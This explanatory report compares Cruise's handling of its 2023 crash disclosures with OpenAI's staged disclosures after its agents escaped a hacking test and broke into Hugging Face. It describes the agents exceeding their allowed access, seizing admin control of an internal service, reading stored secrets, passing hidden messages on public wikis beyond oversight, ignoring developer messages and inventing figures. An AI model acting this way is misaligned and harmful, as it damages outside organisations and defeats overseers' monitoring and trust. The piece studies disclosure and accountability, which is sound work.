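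Cruise posted its first press statement at 12:53 a.m. It did not mention the dragging, which its drafters did not yet know about. Staff also prepared a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". At 3:45 a.m. an engineer, Matt Wood, told colleagues on Slack that the car had moved again with the pedestrian apparently underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed.

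Senior leaders then considered correcting the statement but decided not to because, one participant recalled, they thought Cruise would lose credibility by editing it. Well into the afternoon, staff kept giving reporters the false line and showing them a video that ended before the dragging. The communications chief, Aaron McLear, rather than a lawyer, made the legal claim that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". When a lawyer saw the "complete stop" line on 13 October, they replied, "I don't think we can say this", and Cruise dropped it. An earlier legal review might have kept the line out of the news.

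Officials received different information depending on which meeting they attended.

| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them on 3 October | When Cruise gave them evidence of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials | The full video; staff confirmed the second movement when asked | In that meeting |
| NHTSA | A video that cut out; nobody mentioned the dragging | The full video that afternoon; a written account in November |
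| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A video, though the two sides dispute which one; nobody mentioned the dragging | The full video on 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that left out the dragging | The full video on 19 October |
| Reporters | A shortened video and, in some cases, the "complete stop" line | A blog post on 24 October |

Cruise's staff had planned to play the video without describing it and wait for questions. At the NHTSA briefing, Wood's internet connection failed, and Wood once paused the video to take questions and never restarted it. The DMV's officials said they had not seen the dragging. The failed connection does not excuse the staff's silence, because several people in those meetings knew about the dragging, which was the most important fact, and could have disclosed it in one sentence.

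### Who reviewed Cruise's reports?

Before the NHTSA briefing, deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly" and said Cruise would need to explain it, but nobody did. The team's prepared answers had Fenrick saying that Cruise had not identified a fault in the car's response. Afterwards another lawyer, Andrew Rubenstein, told a colleague that the meeting had gone "as well as it could", but noted that the video had cut out before the car moved again. He expected NHTSA to ask about that movement after receiving the full video.

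NHTSA's crash-reporting order required Cruise to file a report within one day and update it after 10 and 30 days. The written description had to cover events before, during and after the crash.

- **One-day report.** A paralegal who did not know about the dragging wrote the draft. Fenrick and a communications director had to approve it. After comments from Rubenstein, "launching" the pedestrian became "deflecting" her. Nobody discussed adding the dragging.
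- **Ten-day report.** The paralegal asked colleagues for updates, misunderstood a reply about the pedestrian's medical condition, and reported that nothing had changed. No lawyer appears to have reviewed it.
- **30-day report.** Rubenstein thought the dragging could wait for the recall report. At GM's urging, chief legal officer Jeff Bleich told staff to be "complete and accurate", and Cruise added that the car had pulled the pedestrian forward.

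Bleich's instruction improved disclosure, but other lawyers limited it by reading NHTSA's reporting order narrowly. They argued that the purpose of the crash report was to tell NHTSA that a crash had occurred. Quinn Emanuel rejected that reading because the order explicitly required post-crash details.

Much of the rest was poor organisation. More than 200 employees joined the online "war room", yet nobody took charge of what Cruise told regulators. Bleich reported going into the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging. If Cruise's lawyers had carefully planned a concealment, the company would hardly have sent the full video to NHTSA the same day. One episode is more ambiguous. After the DMV asked for a longer video on 10 October, staff debated what to hand over and when, citing legal concerns. They first showed a version without the clearest camera angles, then uploaded the full video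 when officials objected.

Cruise's wording became plainer over time. On 19 October, it told the Public Utilities Commission in writing that the car had tried to reach a "minimal risk condition" by pulling out of its lane. Five days later, in its blog post, it described the car as "pulling the individual forward". In January 2024, it wrote that the car had "dragged the individual". The first version was technically correct, but a reader who had not watched the video would not have learned from it that anyone was under the car.

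### What regulators and prosecutors did

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because of the crash and partly because Cruise had not disclosed the second movement. Cruise stopped all driverless operations three days later and recalled 950 vehicles in November. By January, 11 employees involved in the briefings had left, and Cruise had announced it would cut 24% of its workforce.

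Fortune (2024) reported that the Public Utilities Commission threatened a fine of up to $1.5 million and that Cruise offered $75,000. They settled for $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 over the incomplete crash reports. That November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

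These fines were tiny for a company that had been planning to expand to several cities, and losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. A lawyer who weighed only the likely fines against the embarrassment of disclosure would have badly underestimated how much staying quiet could hurt the company.

The criminal admission is also hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators, although the firm had called that finding provisional. As at GM, the company's own investigators gave a detailed and critical account of events but a milder judgment of motive than prosecutors later obtained. The timeline in an AI developer's commissioned investigation is therefore probably more reliable than its conclusions about intent.

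### What carries over to AI models?

NHTSA's crash-reporting order is a more useful model for AI than the five-day recall rule. The order required a report whenever an automated driving system had been active within 30 seconds of a crash that caused injury or property damage. Cruise's lawyers could argue about what to write, but they did not have to decide whether the car was defective before filing. A rule for AI agents could similarly require a report whenever an agent enters a system without permission, whatever the cause.

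The recall rule is harder to apply to AI because there is no agreed definition of a defect in a model. GM had specified how much force it should take to turn its switch, and the parts fell short. The law was also fairly clear, because a judge in a 1976 case against GM had treated a fault that made cars stop running as a safety defect. Most of a model's behaviour has no comparable specification. A model may refuse a dangerous request a thousand times and then comply, and the developer can call that a defect, a known limitation or customer misuse.

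Developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave, and a regulator could treat a serious departure from them as a defect. But developers write these descriptions themselves and can revise them. Their lawyers would have a reason to keep them vague, much as GM advised employees in its slides to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

Repairing an AI model also differs from repairing a car. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for every user at once, so it has less excuse for delay than GM, which needed replacement parts. It cannot change or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. It may also struggle to show that a repair works. Cruise could say that its new software would have kept the car still in the October crash, but retraining a model to resist one kind of attack does not prove that it will resist a slightly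 different one.

The closest parallel between Cruise and AI developers may be the habits of technology companies. Luu, a blogger who summarised the Cruise report, argues that the conduct it condemns is normal in the technology industry and that Cruise was probably more open than most large firms. This is one observer's judgment rather than a survey finding. If Luu is right, an AI developer could repeat Cruise's mistakes without any lawyer advising silence, by letting its ordinary communications staff handle an incident in which someone was hurt.

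## What did OpenAI disclose after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and when?

OpenAI quickly admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but took another five weeks to disclose that its staff had noticed agents misbehaving as early as May. It added to its account several times in between, so readers can compare the versions to see which facts came out late.

The agents, which OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, got out of their test environment, entered Hugging Face's systems, and copied some of its internal data and code.

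### What happened and when OpenAI disclosed it

Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had given a talk about the incident at Black Hat, a security conference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs that talk from the video.

| Date (2026) | Event | Where OpenAI disclosed it |
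|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get round limits on their internet access. Around this time, an internal team notices. | The agents' actions in the Black Hat talk; what the team saw in the August report |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to agents misusing an internal service. On-call staff advise that the test can continue. | August report |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of that service. | Black Hat talk |
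| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | Statement of 21 July, without dates |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in but does not know whose AI model carried it out. | Public at the time |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. | Black Hat talk |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. | Black Hat talk |
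| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, contacts Hugging Face, and learns that both companies are probably investigating the same attack. | Black Hat talk |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. | Public at the time |
| 28 and 29 July | OpenAI adds two updates to the announcement. | Public at the time |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff speak at Black Hat. | Public at the time |
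| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research publish a separate review. | Public at the time |

OpenAI disclosed what the agents did before it disclosed what its staff had seen of it. Willison's timeline of the talk does not include the 27 June alert or the team that noticed a problem in May.

Those early signs gave OpenAI chances to stop the agents before anyone outside was harmed. The internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left one another notes, and had seen agents reaching the internet when they should not have. OpenAI's account of events in May does not mention any response. On 27 June, responders worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the message board, but the test continued.

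OpenAI reacted more strongly on 5 July. It took the affected service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It then resumed hacking tests on 7 July, four days before agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

According to OpenAI, the model that led the attack was an internal research prototype trained while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. By 8 July its agents had found a new way to exchange messages. A firmer response in May might have changed how the model behaved in July, though nobody has shown that it would have.

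### Did OpenAI wait ten days to tell Hugging Face?

Early coverage suggested that OpenAI had been slow to admit responsibility. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article based on a *Wall Street Journal* report, counted from the start of the intrusion on 11 July to the week of OpenAI's announcement. The count is roughly right, but the headline could suggest that OpenAI knew about the intrusion for ten days and said nothing.

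By OpenAI's dates, most of the time between the intrusion and the public statement passed before OpenAI knew about the intrusion. It began early on 11 July, and the alert came more than eight days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. OpenAI did not at first connect the alert with Hugging Face. It found the credentials and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, less than 36 hours after the alert. The public statement followed on 21 July.

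Other evidence supports this order of events. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cited people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the attack. The article was published before OpenAI gave any dates. OpenAI's question to Hugging Face on 17 July also makes more sense if OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote after about a day of working with OpenAI that the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent".

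This evidence is good but incomplete. OpenAI is the only named source for the alert's exact date, and the outside reviewers did not check that date. Reuters' sources may have included OpenAI employees.

OpenAI could still be at fault even though it detected the attack late. By 5 July, it knew that agents in a hacking test had taken control of one of its own services, and two days later it started the tests again. A lawyer for an injured company could use this to argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger. That argument would be more useful than claiming that OpenAI hid the attack for ten days, which the dates contradict.

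### How OpenAI's account changed

Each version of the account covered the cause, the company's knowledge and the extent of the damage differently.

| Version | Cause | What OpenAI knew | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July statement | Models "hyperfocused" on a narrow test goal, with some safeguards deliberately switched off | Its security team found the activity; no date | OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face |
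| 28 and 29 July updates | An unknown flaw in a named product, JFrog's Artifactory, let the models reach the internet | No date | Also four accounts on four other services, and "a few" more in other tests |
| 5 August talk | Agents with impossible tasks began leaving one another messages in May | The July outage, the alert of 19 July and the discovery of 20 July | Also two takeovers of an internal OpenAI service |
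| 26 August report | Also shared credentials, gaps in monitoring and a prototype trained to be persistent | Signs that staff saw around 26 May and on 27 June | Also detailed figures for both companies |

In July OpenAI did not say when staff had first seen a problem. At Black Hat it described an outage on 4 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outage led to an internal investigation, which found that the agents had compromised the service. The August report was the first disclosure that staff had seen a problem in May.

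The biggest change concerned how OpenAI had learned of the attack. In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Because this sentence followed a description of the attack on Hugging Face, a reader could easily think that OpenAI had detected the attack as it happened. The alert concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI linked this activity to the attack partly because Hugging Face told it that the credentials OpenAI had found had already been replaced after the attack. The sentence was accurate about the alert, but it left out Hugging Face's contribution and that OpenAI had missed the attack.

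The first statement did not mention the takeover that OpenAI had discovered on 5 July, either. OpenAI wrote that it had reported a flaw in the package software to the vendor. It did not say that agents had exploited a different flaw in the same product in June, or that it had reported that flaw on 6 July. The people drafting the statement may not have connected the two events within a day. OpenAI had another week before its 28 July update, but the update mentioned only other flaws that its models had identified "as part of our review".

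Some of the changes made OpenAI look better. The July correction about the "pre-release model" removed the suggestion that the model might soon be on sale, and OpenAI added that "no models planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face".

The last four words limited that assurance to the attack on Hugging Face. In August OpenAI disclosed that on 19 July agents running on a different internal model had regained administrator access to the internal service. That model came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI described as its next model. OpenAI stressed that the two had different later training and that the 19 July model was not meant for release either. The July assurance was therefore true, and a broader one would probably have been true too, but a customer waiting for Astra might have wanted to know that the two models were related.

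OpenAI was also slow to say how many models took part. Its first statement, carefully worded in July, named two as part of "a combination", which left room for more. When Fortune asked, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pointed out that the company had not said there were only two. The August report counts two in the attack on Hugging Face.

In the July update, OpenAI also said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype. According to the August report, OpenAI found another version from the same model family still running and shut it down on 29 July, the day after the update. The update may have been accurate about the prototype, but the later discovery shows why a company might prefer to wait before announcing that it has finished containing an incident.

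The talk and the report differ on what OpenAI knew about the agents' messages in early July. Fortune (2026), reporting on the talk, wrote that OpenAI discovered the messages and shut down the operation. In Willison's timeline, the company deleted them after the outage. In the report, OpenAI wrote that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time".

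Both accounts can be true if responders removed the messages without telling their leaders what they meant. The report supports this reading, because responders had already identified the message board on 27 June. But OpenAI did not explain why that finding did not reach the leaders, or say whether other managers knew of it. The deletion may have affected only the copy that agents could still use, because OpenAI says it preserved the service's storage on 5 July. A plaintiff would want that confirmed, because the messages are evidence.

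OpenAI disclosed more about its weak controls in August than it had in July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. OpenAI's July statement was mostly about the models, though it also promised stronger monitoring and containment. In August, OpenAI explained that many agents had shared one set of credentials and that its monitoring had focused on other work, but it still introduced the test setup under a heading that called it "a secure environment".

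The final report also gave figures for the damage, none of which were in the July statement. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. On OpenAI's side, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, on 19 July. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

### Hugging Face's own account

Hugging Face published before OpenAI, although it knew less about who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated three days after the attack ended, said that an autonomous AI system had reached internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still checking whether the attacker had taken customers' data and did not know which AI model the attacker had used.

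Hugging Face's full technical account followed on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, including 7,677 on 11 July. OpenAI published its update the day after Hugging Face's account. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared the two disclosures and noted that OpenAI had still not said when it realised its models were responsible.

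The comparison with Hugging Face is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. Hugging Face had been investigating for about two weeks, while OpenAI had known of its own involvement for eight days and had helped with Hugging Face's report. OpenAI also named the software through which the agents reached the internet, which Hugging Face had not done. And Hugging Face, as the victim, could describe the attack without admitting to having caused it, although it did have to explain weaknesses in its own systems to its customers.

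By the end of August, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it notably less technical than Hugging Face's report, which included lines of code and evidence from the company's systems. OpenAI's report was almost all text. It left out the prompt that researchers had given the agents, and OpenAI did not answer a question about the omission. Forlini also noted that the report lacked the agents' messages that OpenAI had shown at Black Hat, though it does quote one agent message from May, a harmless request for a missing file.

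OpenAI eventually published a fuller chronology than Hugging Face could. Its report ends with a table that times events to the minute and starts on 20 April, long before Hugging Face could have seen anything. But the report gives outsiders less of the underlying evidence to check than Hugging Face's does.

Hugging Face's disclosures also suggest that an omission does not necessarily point to lawyers. Its first notice left out the exact dates of the attack, and nobody has suggested that it was protecting an attacker. On 29 July, it changed its technical account to make clear that Modal had not been hacked. Forlini says it did so quietly, whereas OpenAI dated its updates. Even victims commonly leave out a date or correct a sentence in the first weeks of an investigation.

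### What the outside reviewers were allowed to examine

OpenAI faced public pressure for more detail within days. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asked the company to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, wanted a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted a list of 13 points to explore. On 23 July Brockman declined to answer reporters' questions because the investigation was continuing. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

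Greenblatt was soon one of the three people OpenAI let in. The reviewers reached an agreement with the company on 29 July. Wijk and colleagues set out its terms in their own report:

- **Time.** OpenAI first offered two days on its premises. It invited the reviewers back twice, after they pointed out gaps in the data, which made six days in total.
- **Period.** OpenAI set the dates as 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the material that the reviewers saw came from 7 July or later.
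- **Questions.** The agreement listed seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for one of them, on whether the test itself contributed. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the company's response were all excluded.
- **Money.** OpenAI did not pay for the review. It did supply free use of its models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000.
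- **Publication.** Besides using its right to remove non-public information, OpenAI commented on the draft, and the reviewers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

The reviewers added a statement at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is more useful than a report with unexplained gaps, because readers can tell whether the missing material would have changed the findings. But the reviewers could vouch only for the answers to their seven questions and for the material OpenAI had given them.

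Critics thought the terms gave OpenAI too much control. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to the company that it "may have limited an independent audit", citing a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. The formal period was 18 days, but the complaint about the data is close to right. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams objected that everyone known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel companies to produce documents and testimony, and that could still work with groups like METR.

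According to The Decoder, METR had asked for outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to training data and the ability to run the models involved. In this case the reviewers could not run the prototype that did most of the damage, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use it either. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

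The reviewers nonetheless called the exercise an "excellent precedent". They valued being brought in while OpenAI was still investigating, and found its researchers forthcoming. OpenAI gave them more data when they asked, and let them publish unflattering findings. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, which is a reason to read its praise with some care.

The two sides judge OpenAI's offer against different standards. It was generous compared with the usual practice, in which no outsider sees anything, but far weaker than an official accident investigation, in which the company under examination does not choose the dates or the questions. The reviewers were not asked whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, a question that proved important within two weeks, when OpenAI confirmed the German wiki incident (Nolan, 2026).

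For anyone studying disclosure, the exclusions matter more than the redactions. The review is an outside check on what the agents did, but it cannot confirm when OpenAI's staff understood the danger, who decided to restart the tests, or why the company left certain facts out of its July statement. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, so they did not verify it. Raw records might have helped, but Representative Casar's office called OpenAI's 31 August reply "insufficient" because it lacked the logs he had requested.

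### Legal caution and the other explanations

None of these documents shows directly what lawyers did about disclosure. OpenAI acknowledged that outside counsel took part in the response, but did not say whether the lawyers edited a statement, chose its date or negotiated the reviewers' terms. We can only ask which explanations fit each disclosure choice.

Uncertainty explains much of what OpenAI left out of its 21 July statement. The company could not yet have traced every account the agents had used or measured what they had taken from Hugging Face. Waiting until August for those figures was reasonable, and the early statement gave other companies a useful warning.

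Security concerns explain why OpenAI at first withheld details of the software flaw. It named the product on 28 July, and by the next day JFrog had confirmed that the flaw was fixed. Security is a weaker reason for omitting the agents' messages in August, because OpenAI had already shown some of them to an audience of hackers and security staff.

Commercial interests could explain the quick correction about the "pre-release" model, which separated the attack from products that OpenAI hoped to sell. They could also explain why OpenAI kept the prototype's training methods secret, since it treated them as intellectual property.

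These explanations fit the missing discovery date less well. OpenAI knew on 21 July that the alert had come two days earlier. The date would not have helped an attacker or revealed a trade secret. It would have shown that the company had missed an attack by its own agents for more than a week, which a plaintiff could use to argue that its monitoring was careless. A lawyer would have had good reason to leave the date out of a first statement, and so would a communications adviser who wanted to avoid bad publicity. OpenAI may also have wanted to check its records before giving a date.

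OpenAI's decision to separate its August report from the rest of its inquiry is also consistent with legal caution. The report concentrates on technical lessons. OpenAI said it was separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing, and a reader would expect to learn from that review who made the decisions in May and June. The reviewers' terms also left out safeguards and the company's response. A negligence claim would depend on those subjects, but three researchers with two days on site could hardly have covered them anyway.

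OpenAI also made choices that went against its narrow legal interest. Two days after the state attorneys general sent their letter, OpenAI staff spoke at Black Hat about problems going back to May. In the August report, the company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also said that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

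That last sentence would help a plaintiff argue that OpenAI could have prevented the attack. OpenAI could try to exclude it under Rule 407, but a court might treat it as a finding rather than a repair. A lawyer trying only to limit liability would probably have cut it, but one who expected a Senate inquiry might have left it in, reasoning that officials would find the missed signs anyway and would be harsher if OpenAI had hidden them. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* later described such an inquiry.

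## Did lawyers hold back other agent incidents at OpenAI?

Four people told Reuters that legal advisers were among those at OpenAI who resisted a wider investigation of its agents. This is the most direct public allegation that lawyers affected what an AI developer learned, and so could disclose, about its own incidents. OpenAI denied it, but much of the allegation could be true without contradicting the wording of the denial.

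### The allegation and the denial

On 4 September 2026, nine days after OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, Seetharaman and Satter published *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Citing two people familiar with the matter, they reported that OpenAI officials had learned weeks earlier that agents were using DseWiki, a German programmers' wiki, as a message board, and had kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Separately, citing four people, they reported that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, but others in the company, "including legal advisers", resisted.

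An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." This denies only that the legal team discouraged investigation of one incident. Lawyers could have welcomed an inquiry into the wiki but opposed extending it to other sites, or advised against publishing the results. "Our legal team" also may not include outside counsel, who took part in the Hugging Face response. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, called the denial "specific (and quite narrow)", though it may have been an honest answer to the reporters' question.

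Some later press accounts changed the allegation.

| Account | Who held back | What they held back |
|---|---|---|
| Seetharaman and Satter, citing two people | OpenAI officials | News of the wiki |
| Seetharaman and Satter, citing four people | People inside OpenAI, including legal advisers | A wider investigation |
| Nolan, summarising Reuters for Fortune | OpenAI executives | Employees who knew about the wiki |
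| OpenAI's denial | Not the legal team | Investigation of "the incident" |

The Reuters article of 4 September mentions neither executives silencing employees nor a denial that lawyers had done so. Silencing employees would be much harder to defend than resisting a wider inquiry, which is a decision about scope of the kind managers make all the time.

Nobody has reported what the legal advisers said or why. They could have had a legitimate reason to keep the inquiries separate, since an investigation with no fixed limits may never finish. They could also have worried that a wider search would add to the documents that states could later demand, because the Iowa Attorney General and 14 other attorneys general had already told OpenAI to preserve its records.

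### When OpenAI learned about the wiki

OpenAI had given these agents web research tasks and meant them only to read the internet. But some old wikis accept edits through the same type of request that a browser uses to open a page, so the agents could still leave one another answers. According to Willison's timeline, they made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and began posting on DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator started deleting the posts on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, then stopped on 22 June, except for a brief return at the start of July.

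The Nightingale collective, the research group that uncovered this, thinks OpenAI staff shut the agents down. Its evidence is that visitors linked to OpenAI came to the wiki shortly before the activity stopped. If the group is right, someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki 74 days before the public did and 19 days before other agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

That is consistent with the report that officials learned of it only "weeks" before September. Engineers may have stopped a batch of misbehaving agents without telling anyone senior, much as news of the internal message board, discovered in late June, didn't reach OpenAI's incident leaders. But "weeks" suggests that officials knew before the company published its technical report on 26 August.

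OpenAI's spokesperson said that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. The tasks were different, and nobody has shown that one group of agents influenced the other. But the internal message board dates from about 8 May, three days before the first test edits on a public wiki. Two groups of agents had found ways to pass messages at almost the same time, which is useful for estimating how common the behaviour is. OpenAI could have mentioned the wiki in the August report without claiming a connection.

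A lawyer would have seen that OpenAI's knowledge of the wiki in June would help a plaintiff argue that the company should have expected trouble in July.

Willison doubts that anyone would attempt a cover-up when the evidence was on public websites. That is a reasonable objection, but evidence on DseWiki could easily go unnoticed. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers found the posts in late August because the Hugging Face attack had prompted them to search the internet for other agents, so OpenAI's admission of that attack had made it more likely that outsiders would find another incident.

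### The missing standard and the new framework

OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not publicly disclosed the wiki episode. It wrote on X that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing misalignment incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. It also said it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies.

The claim that no standard existed is partly right. OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for reporting serious security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web concluded that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit either category. OpenAI's own *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, also includes a section on identifying critical safety incidents and reporting them externally, but it is debatable whether the wiki met the company's definition of "critical".

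A company can also publish without a standard. When OpenAI introduced its new scheme, it pointed to several findings about misalignment that it had already shared, though no rule had required it to share them.

The promised framework appeared on 16 September. Fried and Sabin report that any employee can flag a suspected case for OpenAI's safety and alignment teams, who then assign it to one of three tracks:

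- **Ready for disclosure.** OpenAI will publish a report within six business days.
- **Minor investigation.** OpenAI will publish within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation.** Publication will take longer. This track will generally cover complex cases involving third parties.

OpenAI says it will favour transparency when it is unsure how significant an incident is, and may issue a first notice before an investigation ends. Employees who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if others overrule them.

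These are real commitments, and the short deadlines would make it harder for a minor incident to go unreported. The slow track is the weak part because it covers the incidents most likely to have outside victims, who would benefit most from a quick warning. OpenAI would probably have put the wiki incident on that track. The appeals process also ends inside the company, so it would not help if senior leaders themselves had decided not to disclose.

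The scheme gives lawyers a recognised role by letting legal obligations delay the release of details. Read literally, "legal obligations" covers a court order or a confidentiality agreement but not a fear of being sued. In practice, the legal department will probably decide which of these applies.

OpenAI published six reports with the framework. In one, a model had written instructions to itself to ignore messages from developers, and OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries. In another, a model searched GitHub for exposed access keys, then invented earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour in the six reports during the previous six months. Fried and Sabin report that the earliest incident happened in October, 11 months before publication, so staff may have noticed some of the behaviour long after it occurred.

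### Disclosure under pressure

In September, as reporters, researchers and officials pressed it for answers, OpenAI disclosed much more about its agents than it had in August.

| Date (2026) | Pressure | What OpenAI did next |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general demand that it keep records | Gave a conference talk and published its technical report, without mentioning the wiki |
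| 4 September | Researchers and Reuters reveal the wiki | Confirmed the episode the next day |
| 9 September | Investigators find more than 10 further sites; a senator asks for a list of all incidents by 24 September | Published the framework and six reports on 16 September |
| 24 September | The senator's deadline | Disclosed leaked data on 25 September; had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September |
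| 16 November | California sues | Announced four outside evaluators the same day |

The order of events cannot prove that pressure caused each disclosure, since OpenAI had already begun a broad review of its agents' activity, which could be expected to find more incidents over time. The clearest case of pressure causing a disclosure is the confirmation of 5 September, because OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks and acknowledged it within a day of the Reuters story.

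Officials had less success than the researchers, whose evidence OpenAI could not plausibly deny. The 15 attorneys general had demanded that OpenAI keep records, but not that it publish anything. The two House members who wrote to the company got no answers, according to Representative Ryan. That led Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, to ask whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. A congressional letter without a subpoena is only a request, so a lawyer can advise a company to decline it.

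In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked for every incident in which agents had escaped containment. He also asked when OpenAI had learned of the other sites, why it had not disclosed them, and when its board-level safety committee had heard about the breaches. The letter quotes an OpenAI staff member who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

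*OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, by Satter and Seetharaman, reported that six sets of investigators had found agents' messages on more than 10 other sites, including hobbyists' wikis and link shorteners run by two universities. One of the Nightingale researchers counted 23. In its answers to the press that day, OpenAI did not directly address how many sites its agents had used or say why it had kept quiet. It said that it had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". That may well be true, but it only compares other activity with the worst incident and does not tell site owners whether agents used their sites. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him.

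By late September OpenAI had begun sending further notices to affected parties in stages, starting with cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a website. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a Newsroom America report, the company also disclosed that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. It was removing users' images that agents had posted to hosting sites.

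OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that four of them were Australian government bodies.

As the number of disclosures grew, the public account of each incident became less detailed. Hugging Face got a 37-page report. The other organisations got private notices, while the public got anonymised summaries sorted into types such as "access control bypass" and "use of exposed credentials". OpenAI gave the most detail about its six misalignment cases, which mostly concerned its own tests and users' tasks and so were less likely to lead to a lawsuit. A cautious lawyer would want this pattern, but so would many of the victims, because naming a small organisation with weak security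 could attract other attackers.

OpenAI adopted the term "agent spam" for agents' posts on other people's websites. The term is accurate for many of the sites, and Reuters also compared the posts to spam. It is less accurate for DseWiki, where agents created backup pages to get around a moderator's deletions and apparently tampered with the site. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that the tampering amounted to attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed this. The choice of word has legal consequences because spam is a nuisance, whereas hacking can be a crime and trigger duties to report.

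Sending the notices went against OpenAI's narrow legal interest. With each one, OpenAI was telling an organisation that it might have a claim, and *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) connected the company's growing legal exposure to the notices. A careful lawyer could still have recommended sending them, because an organisation that learned of an intrusion from a journalist would have the same claim and also a reason to allege concealment.

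### What California's complaint alleges

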